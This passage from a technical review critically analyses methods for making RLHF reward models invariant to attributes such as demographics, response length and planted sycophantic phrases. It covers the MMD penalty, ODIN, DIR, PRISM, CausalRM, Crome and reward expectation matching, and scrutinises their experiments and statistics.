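The printed implicit average for label-conditional matching is 0.158, but the three implicit values average 0.168. Either the printed average is wrong or one of the three values is about 0.03 too high. Marginal matching has the lowest implicit average either way.

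The explicit coefficients are all tiny. Starting from even odds, the ordinary reward model's average of 0.018 corresponds to a 50.4% chance of "yes", and the average of 0.009 for both penalised versions corresponds to 50.2%. The implicit averages correspond to 55.6% for the ordinary reward model, 54.2% for label-conditional matching (using 0.168) and 52.7% for marginal matching.

Most of the improvement in implicit bias is in age. For gender and race alone, the average coefficient is 0.21 for the ordinary reward model, 0.22 for label-conditional matching and 0.14 for marginal matching. Label-conditional matching therefore brought no overall improvement outside age, and it raised the gender coefficient from 0.181 to 0.264. Marginal matching cut the gender coefficient by more than half but hardly changed the race coefficient.

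The age figures are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are generally more biased in implicit scenarios, but both versions state the age as a number. Under the ordinary reward model, the age coefficient is 0.007 in one version and 0.261 in the other, so something other than the indirectness of the cue must account for the difference.

If the researchers kept the original coding, the age coefficient is the shift per standard deviation of age, about 26 years. A coefficient of 0.261 would then mean that, if the chance of a "yes" is 50% at age 60, it is 60% at one end of the age range (20 to 100) and 40% at the other. With marginal matching, the chances at the two ends would be 51% and 49%.

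One alternative explanation is that the penalty merely weakened the reward and so kept the policy close to the starting model. This could explain the explicit results, since the penalised policies average 0.009, between the starting model's 0.007 and the ordinary reward model's 0.018. But it cannot explain the implicit results, because the starting model has a higher average than any trained policy.

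Another possibility is that the penalised policies distinguish less between cases of any kind. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model could eliminate discrimination by giving the same answer to every question. So when they tested prompts that tell a model to ignore demographics, they also checked how well its decisions correlated with the original ones. Two of the prompts kept a correlation of about 92% while reducing the average coefficient to about 0.15. The same check would be easy to run on policies trained with an MMD penalty, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

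### What the coefficients leave out

The regression produces a separate coefficient for each race and gender, and these can be negative. The table has a single positive number for each attribute, and the paper does not explain how the coefficients were combined. If each number is an average of signed coefficients, favouring one race and disfavouring another would partly cancel out.

Without the coefficients' signs, readers also cannot tell which groups gained and which lost. Claude 2, the model in the original study, favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. *Discrimination by LLMs* likewise found that explicit mentions of youth, female gender or an African-American background made "yes" more likely. Moving such coefficients to zero removes an advantage for some groups and a disadvantage for others. Tamkin and colleagues deliberately leave open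 whether developers should correct favourable treatment of historically disadvantaged groups.

The regression has no interaction terms, so it would miss a bias against, say, older Black women that does not appear in the separate averages for age, race and gender. The main reason to use 60 combined bins instead of 12 separate ones is to catch such biases, and the regression cannot show whether the combined bins helped. The paper also reports no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so a change as small as the one for race (0.230 to 0.213) is uninformative.

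Yes/no questions also don't measure differences in the quality of longer answers. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups, whereas in the table above it reduced the implicit average from 0.334 to 0.224. These results can both be right, because a model may approve two applicants' loans equally often and still give one applicant worse advice.

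### What the win rate can detect

Wang and colleagues tested whether the penalty made the policies less useful. They sampled 1,000 prompts from the HH-RLHF test set and had GPT-4o compare each penalised policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. They conclude that the penalty had minimal effect on general utility.

This makes a large overall loss unlikely, but a smaller one could go unnoticed. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Losses on particular kinds of prompt are even harder to see. If the right answer depended on a person's demographic group in 5% of the prompts, and the penalised policy won only 30% of those comparisons instead of 50%, the overall win rate would fall by one point.

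The order of the answers may also have affected the results, because the judge's template puts the penalised policy's answer first and the baseline's second. The template includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but the paper doesn't mention repeating the comparison with the order reversed. If the judge still leaned towards the first answer, that would favour the penalised policy and could hide a loss to the baseline.

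### Planting a concept in reviews

The concept experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon's shoe department, with three concepts for each source. Each preference pair contrasted the right sentiment word ("positive" or "negative") with the wrong one. The concept labels and bias measure come from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

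Wang and colleagues do not make entirely clear how they planted the correlation in the new experiment. They write that they filtered the data so that all positive reviews mentioned the concept, which means that any review without it was negative. But they also say that they followed Zhou and colleagues, who filtered the reviews that mention the concept and kept only those with the more common sentiment. That sentiment was negative for "service" on Yelp and "size" on Amazon, and positive for the other seven concepts.

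Two accuracy figures measure performance: Acc@C on reviews that mention the concept and Acc@NoC on those that don't. Bias@C compares how the concept affects accuracy for each sentiment:

$$\text{Bias@C} = \big(A^{+}_{C} - A^{+}_{\text{no }C}\big) - \big(A^{-}_{C} - A^{-}_{\text{no }C}\big)$$

Here $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ are the accuracies on positive and negative reviews, in per cent. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of positive food reviews and 85% of other positive reviews, but 80% of negative food reviews and 90% of other negative reviews. Its Bias@C is $10 - (-10) = 20$. If positive and negative reviews are equally common in both groups, Acc@C and Acc@NoC are both 87.5%, so comparing them would not reveal the bias.

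Bias@C measures how much a concept raises the share of "positive" answers among positive reviews and among negative reviews, and adds the two increases. The ordinary reward model scored 18.88 for "price" on Yelp, so mentioning price made a "positive" answer about 9.4 percentage points more likely, averaged over the two sentiments.

### Bias and accuracy together

The following table averages the published results over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the sign of Bias@C.

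| Dataset and reward model | Size of Bias@C | Acc@C | Acc@NoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ordinary | 13.9 | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| Yelp, label-conditional | 0.6 | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Yelp, marginal | 3.8 | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| IMDB, ordinary | 18.2 | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| IMDB, label-conditional | 6.2 | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| IMDB, marginal | 11.7 | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| Amazon, ordinary | 9.9 | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Amazon, label-conditional | 1.8 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
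| Amazon, marginal | 2.3 | 65.3% | 58.3% |

Both versions reduced the size of the bias for all nine concepts, which is unlikely to be chance. On Yelp, accuracy also rose. For "price", label-conditional matching reduced Bias@C from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99% on reviews that mention price, and from 59% to 97% on the rest.

The ordinary reward model is a weak baseline, however. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a model far smaller than Llama-3 8B, on their own concept-biased versions of the Yelp and IMDB reviews. Without any correction, its accuracy ranged from 89% to 98%, and its Bias@C never exceeded 8.7 in absolute value. A Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned on the correct answers should be able to match that. PPO with the ordinary reward model may therefore have made a good classifier worse, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy of the starting model.

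If that is what happened, the Yelp results can be explained without invariance. A penalty that shrinks the rewards keeps the policy closer to its starting model, which would preserve high accuracy. High accuracy limits the bias, because a classifier can only favour one sentiment by making mistakes. With balanced sentiments, the average accuracies under label-conditional matching on Yelp limit Bias@C to at most about 6.6.

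The signs of the ordinary model's biases also cast doubt on the baseline. The biases are −20.9 for "acting" on IMDB and −10.2 for "style" on Amazon, so mentioning the concept made "positive" less likely. The filtering would not produce that under either description, so PPO did not simply exploit the planted correlation when training these classifiers.

### Why a poor classifier shows little bias

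On IMDB, label-conditional matching reduced accuracy to between 55% and 69% on every measure. Bias@C is zero for a classifier that guesses at random, because it gets 50% of each kind of review right. It is also zero for one that always answers "positive", because it gets all positive reviews right and all negative ones wrong regardless of the concept.

Most of the IMDB reduction may be of this kind. If sentiments are balanced, replacing 62% of the ordinary model's answers with coin flips would lower average accuracy from 74.1% to 59.1%, the same drop as with label-conditional matching. It would also lower the average size of Bias@C from 18.2 to 6.8. The reported value with label-conditional matching is 6.2, so the penalty reduced bias only slightly more than random answers would have.

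The "Color" concept on Amazon is better evidence that the penalty can work. Marginal matching reduced Bias@C from 15.5 to 3.9, while accuracy fell by two points on reviews that mention colour and by one point on the others. Replacing enough predictions with coin flips to lower accuracy this much would have left a bias of about 14. A return to a better starting model is also unlikely to explain the reduction, because accuracy did not rise.

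The comparison between the two versions is less reliable because they used different penalty weights, and the paper does not explain how these were chosen. Label-conditional matching used weights of 0.1 on Yelp and Amazon and 0.3 on IMDB, while marginal matching used 0.5, 1 and 3. The poor accuracy of label-conditional matching on IMDB may be due to too high a weight rather than to the method itself.

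Some of the test groups also appear to be small. The three reward models' accuracies on Yelp reviews that do not mention price are all multiples of 1/108, which suggests there may have been only 108 such reviews. If there were 54 of each sentiment, sampling error in this group alone would give the ordinary model's Bias@C a standard error of about 9 points. The pattern over nine concepts is therefore stronger evidence than any single figure.

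### When answers should differ by group

A low coefficient is desirable only if the group should not affect the decision. Discrim-Eval assumes this for all 70 decisions, which include approving someone's enlistment and going on a date. Many people would want age to count in both. Age accounts for most of the improvement in the demographic experiment, so the penalty may have removed some legitimate effects of age.

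Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research too often treats every difference between groups as a bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 give better scores to models that ignore group differences. Yet US law sometimes treats groups differently. The compulsory draft applies to men and not women, and a shop that bans headwear may forbid an applicant's baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab, because the law requires reasonable allowance for religious practice.

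Their own test has 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups and half of which require treating them the same. A model that always treats groups alike gets none of the first half right. The test separates questions of fact, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country, from questions of value, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Designers can dispute the questions of value, and they can leave out benchmarks based on values they do not share. The researchers found that existing ways of reducing bias can make models worse at questions that require distinguishing between groups.

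In principle, an MMD penalty on the score need not have this effect. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a correct answer about the draft and −1 to a wrong one. "The draft applies to you" then scores 1 if the user is a man and −1 if the user is a woman, which violates counterfactual invariance. But each group has one response that scores 1 and one that scores −1, so both the marginal and the label-conditional penalty are zero. The penalty does not control which answer scores higher under a given prompt, which helps in this case.

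A penalty on the hidden representation is riskier because, if the representation no longer contains the user's gender, the final layer cannot use gender to identify the correct answer. Demir and colleagues describe the method as making internal representations independent of the attribute, which is one of the two readings the original paper allows.

Some models may fail to use what they have learned about a relevant difference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. Splitting the task into those two steps improved results on four benchmarks with ten models. If this explanation is right, training that rewards equal treatment everywhere could strengthen that default even if the model retains knowledge of the differences.

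### Constraints on preferences instead of scores

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, constrain a different quantity: the probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ that the reward model assigns to the response people chose. Because this depends on a difference between scores under one prompt, prompt offsets cancel. The method comes in three versions:

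- Demographic parity requires the average probability to be about the same in every group.
- Equalized odds requires this separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness requires it within each value of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age when the subject is education.

The third version compares groups of different people, so it is weaker than the counterfactual fairness discussed earlier. Training adjusts the weight of each constraint automatically and compares every other group with a single reference group. With 60 groups, this takes 59 comparisons instead of the 1,770 needed to compare every pair.

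Choi and colleagues also derive a bound on the unfairness $\Delta$ of the trained policy, meaning the largest difference between groups:

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. In the worst case, one group's rate rises by that much and another's falls by the same amount, so the difference between them changes by $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

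The bound does not depend on the reward, so it holds equally for a biased reward model. It also quickly becomes uninformative, because at a KL divergence of 0.5 the second term is already 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. A policy reaches that divergence if it always gives an answer that the starting model gave 61% of the time. The guarantee is weaker still for small groups, because the divergence is an average over all prompts. A group that appears in 1% of prompts could have a divergence 100 times the average, which would make the limit on its own rate ten times looser.

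According to a second theorem, a policy trained with a constrained reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error term. The proof relies on larger reward gaps producing larger gaps in the policy's probabilities. But the constraint equalises agreement with the labels, and the labels can themselves treat groups differently.

Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Labellers prefer "yes" in 88% of comparisons for group A, which supplies 90% of the data, and "no" in 70% of comparisons for group B. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the starting policy choose either answer with equal probability. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy answers "yes" 88% of the time for A and 30% for B. Demographic parity requires the reward model's average agreement with the labels to be equal for both groups. The lowest-loss way to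 achieve this is for the reward model to become less confident about A and much more confident about B. The policy then answers "yes" 73% of the time for A and 7% for B, so the gap grows from 58 percentage points to 66. If a policy's unfairness is measured by the difference in how often each group gets a "yes", the theorem does not hold in this example.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records its participants' backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the text. In one example, we know only that one visitor to a lawyer's office has a new briefcase and the other uses a wheelchair, and the question is which of them failed to follow the discussion. On such questions, all three constraints reduced the bias score for all three models tested. For Gemma-2-2B, demographic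 parity reduced it from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%.

The improvement is measured against the original language models rather than an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of it may come from the preference training itself. The reward model also picked the answers directly in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of whether a policy trained on its scores would be equally fair.

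## Other ways to remove a known bias, compared with the penalty

The MMD penalty requires a named attribute but no counterfactual texts. It removes differences between groups' score distributions and adds very little computation to a training step. Each alternative below differs on at least one of these points.

| Method | Must the attribute be named? | Are counterfactual texts needed? | What it removes | Extra cost |
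|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | Yes | No | Differences in score distributions between groups | Very small, but batches must be large |
| Correlation penalty | Yes | No | Straight-line trends in the score | Very small |
| Fitted length curve | Yes (length) | No | The average effect of length, whatever its shape | A second small model and more training stages |
| Mutual-information penalty | Yes | No | Any trace of the attribute that a classifier can find | A classifier trained alongside |
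| Kernel margins | Yes | No | Straight-line trends, with more weight on closely matched pairs | A measurement of each attribute for every response |
| Factored representation | No | No | Whatever training keeps out of the part that sets the score | About 5% more training time |
| Generated counterfactuals | No | Yes | Preferences between answers that differ only in irrelevant ways | A language model has to write the texts |
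| Reward expectation matching | Yes | Yes, for prompts | Gaps in average reward between two versions of a prompt | Up to twice as much reward scoring during reinforcement learning |

### Correlation penalties and fitted curves

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two output heads. Training encourages one head's score to correlate with response length and discourages that correlation in the other, which is meant to measure quality. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

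ODIN measures dependence by the Pearson correlation, which captures only linear relationships, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. If equal numbers of 100-, 200- and 300-word answers average 0, 1 and 0 points, the correlation between score and length is zero, but an MMD penalty with three bins would detect the difference. However, a correlation needs no bins, and shrinking all the scores does not lower it. For an attribute with two values, such as the presence of a phrase, zero correlation means equal group averages, which is also what an MMD penalty with a linear kernel requires.

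*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (May 2025) allows the effect of length on the score to take any shape. The method trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small second model to the relation between length and score, and uses the fitted curve to correct the reward model. A designer can plot the curve and judge whether it looks like a bias before removing it. However, the curve also reflects legitimate reasons for longer answers to score higher, and correcting the average score at each length leaves differences in the spread of scores unchanged.

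### A penalty on mutual information

Li and colleagues replace the MMD with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent. They call the method DIR, for debiasing via information optimisation. A small classifier $q$ looks at the difference $\Delta h$ between the reward model's representations of the chosen and the rejected response, and guesses whether the chosen one is longer. The penalty is

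$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b\mid \Delta h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\tilde b\mid \Delta h)\big]$$

where $b$ is the correct answer for the pair and $\tilde b$ is the correct answer for a randomly drawn pair. Suppose both answers are equally common. If the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.10, and if it can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier's task harder.

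The classifier has only two layers, so training it takes little compute. But if it fails to detect information about length, the penalty is small even though the information is still there. MMD has no trained component that could fail this way.

Because DIR compares two responses to the same prompt, prompt offsets cancel in the score difference. However, always subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's brings back the problem with label-conditional matching. In the earlier example, quality $q$ and length $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and labellers pick the response with the higher $q+z$. Among pairs with one long and one short response, the chosen response is always 2 points better in quality when the short one wins, but only 0.29 points better on average when the long one wins, because length often decided the choice. The margin (chosen score minus rejected score) therefore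 depends on which response was longer, even for a reward that tracks quality perfectly. For a reward of the form $q+bz$, the average margins are equal only at $b \approx 0.43$, so full independence would require a bonus for length.

In Li and colleagues' length experiment, the chosen examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The ordinary reward model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on the test set RM-Bench. DIR reduced this modestly, to 0.468. A policy trained on the DIR reward model with PPO averaged 679 tokens on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 754 for the original model.

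For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to responses in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and varied how well the phrase predicted the label. They then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. They also tested InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's representation without naming any attribute. These are the results with 80% of the training data contaminated:

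| Where the phrase appeared in the contaminated data | Ordinary, clean → altered | InfoRM, clean → altered | DIR, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of chosen, 30% of rejected | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 50% of each | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 30% of chosen, 70% of rejected | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

In the top row, DIR nearly eliminates the loss. An invariant reward model should be as accurate on the altered pairs as on the others, but Li and colleagues treat high accuracy on the altered pairs as robustness. If accuracy rises when the phrase is on the rejected response, the reward model is scoring responses lower for containing the phrase. With DIR, accuracy rose by 4.1 points even when the phrase had carried no information in training.

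Across the nine combinations tested, the average accuracy gap between clean and altered pairs was 3.5 points for the ordinary reward model, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. DIR had the highest accuracy on altered pairs in eight of the nine, but InfoRM was closer to invariance. Some of each gap may be due to chance, since the paper's overall accuracies suggest that the clean and altered pairs were different examples.

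DIR handles a second attribute by adding a second classifier, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of combined bins. With penalties on both length and the phrase, accuracy on altered pairs was 85.1% in the top-row setting, slightly below the 86.2% with the phrase penalty alone.

### Kernels on the attributes instead of the scores

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) also uses kernels, but applies them to the attributes. Its method, PRISM, treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as operations that should not affect the reward. The theory requires these operations to form a mathematical group, so each must be reversible. Text fits this requirement poorly, because shortening an answer can remove information that lengthening it does not restore.

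In practice, the designer supplies a numerical feature $\Phi_j$ for each attribute, from a word count or from a language model acting as judge. The training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(x,y^+)-\Phi_j(x,y^-)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one and $\omega_j$ sets how close two feature values must be to count as similar. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar length, tone and so on, and close to 0 when they differ. With fixed features it does not depend on the reward model, so it acts as an extra margin by which the chosen response has to win. For two responses with equal scores and $\lambda_1 K = 1$, the loss pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Training therefore puts more effort into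 pairs whose outcome the named attributes cannot explain.

This puts more emphasis on informative pairs but does not make the score independent of any attribute. The correlation term reduces dependence, but like ODIN's, it detects only linear trends. Because Ye and colleagues compute it over a whole batch, prompt offsets can also help satisfy it. PRISM's advantage over an MMD penalty is convenience, since it handles several attributes, including continuous ones, without binning any of them.

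### Splitting the representation without naming the attribute

All of these methods fail if nobody thought to list the attribute. The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, is meant to avoid this. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated in mechanism to the causal reward model of Wang and colleagues. It splits the representation into two parts:

- The causal part, with 128 dimensions, feeds the layer that computes the score. A penalty limits how much information it can carry.
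- The non-causal part, with 512 dimensions, has no connection to the score. An extra output head tries to predict the preferred response from it, while the rest of the network learns to make that head fail.

Another term requires that the original representation can be reconstructed from the two parts together, so that they can hold information the score does not need. Training on the mathematics data took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model.

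The mechanism gives no reason for a spurious attribute to end up in the non-causal part. In the planted-phrase experiment, the phrase appears in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. If the placements are independent, 68% of pairs have the phrase in exactly one response, and in 94% of those pairs it is the chosen response. The phrase therefore predicts the label well, and the extra head pushes such predictors out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information discourages the causal part from using the phrase. Yang and colleagues prove that training can recover the right split under certain conditions, but preference data alone are not enough to check whether those conditions hold.

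The method nevertheless worked well in tests. With the planted phrase, its accuracy fell by 1.7 points on data like the training data, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary reward model. On mathematics problems, the standard deviation of average normalised scores across length bins was 0.03, and removing the extra head raised it to 0.13, so the head does contribute, though the reason is unclear. The limits on information also contribute, since removing them from both parts cut accuracy with the planted phrase from 70.6% to 46.0%.

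Policies trained on CausalRM also did better. On mathematics problems like those in training, the policy reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary reward model.

### Training on generated counterfactuals

Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), changes the training data instead of the loss. A language model lists the properties that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or completeness, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. Pairing each answer with its rewrite teaches the reward model to reward those properties. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and Crome labels them as ties. It makes some of these ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful.

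A tie label trains the reward model to give both texts in a specific pair the same score, which is much closer to the definition of counterfactual invariance than equal distributions across groups. The designer also doesn't have to name the spurious properties, only the ones that should matter. However, the method needs a large set of generated texts and depends on their quality. If a rewrite meant to change only the tone also removes a useful detail, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore that detail.

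### Matching rewards while training the policy

Demir and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct the policy's training. They work with two versions of a prompt, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in a demographic detail. GRPO judges each answer against others to the same prompt, so it never compares the two versions. Reward expectation matching adds that comparison by minimising

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)],\quad \mu'=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}[r(x',y')]$$

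This is half the squared MMD with a linear kernel. Here, though, both groups contain answers to the same request, so differences in topic or difficulty can't confound the comparison. Because the kernel is linear, the measure misses differences in spread, such as when one group of users gets middling answers and the other gets a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

During training, the method corrects each answer's reward. Suppose answers to $x$ average one point more than answers to $x'$, and the weight on the correction is 0.1. An answer to $x$ that scores two points above the other answers to $x$ then loses 0.2 points, while an equally outstanding answer to $x'$ gains 0.2. The policy can therefore close the gap partly by getting worse on $x$, the favoured version, although the ordinary reward counteracts this.

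Prompt offsets undermine this comparison, because $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts. Skywork's higher scores under prompts that name white or male people, about 0.24 points for an identical answer, would alone make $\mu$ and $\mu'$ differ for a policy that treats everyone the same. Their final method therefore scores both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

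The function $\tau$ applies the word-swapping rules described earlier. If $x$ mentions a woman and $x'$ a man, the first term scores two sets of answers under the woman's prompt, those written for her and those written for the man but reworded for a woman. Any offset for that prompt affects both sets equally. The second term does the same under the man's prompt. The rules are fast enough to run on every sampled answer, but they do not change names and also alter words that refer to other people.

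#### The prompt pairs

The dataset has 2,582 pairs, of which 1,636 contrast black and white people and 946 contrast women and men. One language model wrote the pairs from public sources, mostly general requests and health questions. Another applied the experts' labelling policy to sort them into three classes:

- In 1,737 pairs, the answers should be equivalent. Cooking instructions are an example.
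- In 379 pairs, the detail changes what a correct answer contains, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers.
- In 466 pairs, either approach is acceptable.

The main experiment used only the pairs in the first class. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, first fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts without demographic references. Demir and colleagues then trained it for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO and with each of four corrections, including the two versions of reward expectation matching.

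#### Results

Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap on Discrim-Eval and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. All the corrections reached a similar reward on neutral prompts, and a panel of three language models gave the best ratings to the version that rescores answers under the same prompt. None of the corrections fully prevented bias from growing, and the fine-tuned starting policy remained less biased than the trained ones.

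One of the other corrections shows why the choice of what to match matters. It penalised differences in the policy's next-word probabilities between the two versions of a prompt, which worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on longer answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the policy listed ensuring that women's voices are heard and training staff in gender sensitivity, but for a male executive it described ordinary management duties. The differences in next-word probabilities were very small, but they accumulated over the answer.

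The ratings are uncertain. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how the other version would have read. Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Demir and colleagues also chose the weight on the correction partly because it gave the highest rating, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

They also trained on a mixture that included pairs whose answers should differ, and applied the correction only to pairs whose answers should be equivalent. The policy kept adapting its longer answers when the demographic detail mattered, but it got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer depended on the group, so the correction can affect prompts it isn't applied to. The policy's Discrim-Eval gap ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

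For demographic attributes, this approach is better targeted than an MMD penalty on the reward model, because it compares the policy's own answers for the two groups. It cannot be applied to length, because no two prompts differ only in the length of their answers.

### Direct comparisons with the MMD penalty

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with both ODIN and the MMD penalty, giving those two methods the name of the attribute to remove. The table adds ODIN and CausalRM to the accuracies given earlier:

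| Test | Ordinary | ODIN | MMD | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, like the training data | 67.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other problem sets | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Planted phrase, like the training data | 59.2% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Planted phrase, other datasets | 53.9% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

The standard deviation of scores across length bins was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM did best in every comparison, without being given the attribute. But its developers ran the competing methods themselves, and the settings they chose for CausalRM are close to those that gave its highest accuracy on the same mathematics tests.

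ODIN and the MMD penalty differ by 0.4 or 0.5 points in every row, not much more than the variation between training runs. In these tests, comparing whole distributions gained little over penalising a correlation.

Ng and colleagues also found that their own method did better than the MMD penalty in the other direct comparison, described earlier. Neither team trained a policy on the MMD-penalised reward model, so these results do not show which method leads to better policies.

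Li and colleagues left the MMD penalty out of their sycophancy test because its code was not public. They criticise it, saying that it minimises the distance between the score distributions of chosen and rejected responses and so risks erasing real differences in quality. This misreads the penalty, which compares groups that differ in the attribute. Their worry is justified when the attribute closely follows the label, as in the planted-phrase data, because marginal matching then pulls good and bad responses together. Demir and colleagues compared their methods only with ordinary GRPO and with one another.

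### When the penalty is a reasonable choice

The penalty is best suited to an attribute that is easy to measure but hard to change on its own, and length is the clearest case. Much of the evidence for the penalty comes from planted phrases, where deleting the phrase from every response before training is simpler. If a language model can change the attribute without changing anything else, training on pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, labelled as ties, enforces invariance more directly.

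The attribute should also vary between responses to the same prompt. If it is a property of the prompt, matching rewards across paired prompts addresses the policy's behaviour directly. That corrects the training of only one policy, whereas a corrected reward model can serve several policies or rank samples without further training. A developer who needs such a reward model could instead constrain preferences within each prompt, as Choi and colleagues do.

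To use the penalty, the designer must know enough about the data to choose between marginal and label-conditional matching, and each batch must contain enough responses from each group. If the attribute is unknown, the designer cannot use the penalty, and CausalRM is the more promising option, although its success is not yet well explained.

Even for length, a natural first attempt is to penalise the correlation between scores and lengths, both centred within each prompt, because this requires no choice of kernel, bandwidth or bins. The MMD penalty becomes worthwhile if a plot of the resulting scores against length still shows a curve or a difference in spread that the designer has reason to consider a bias.
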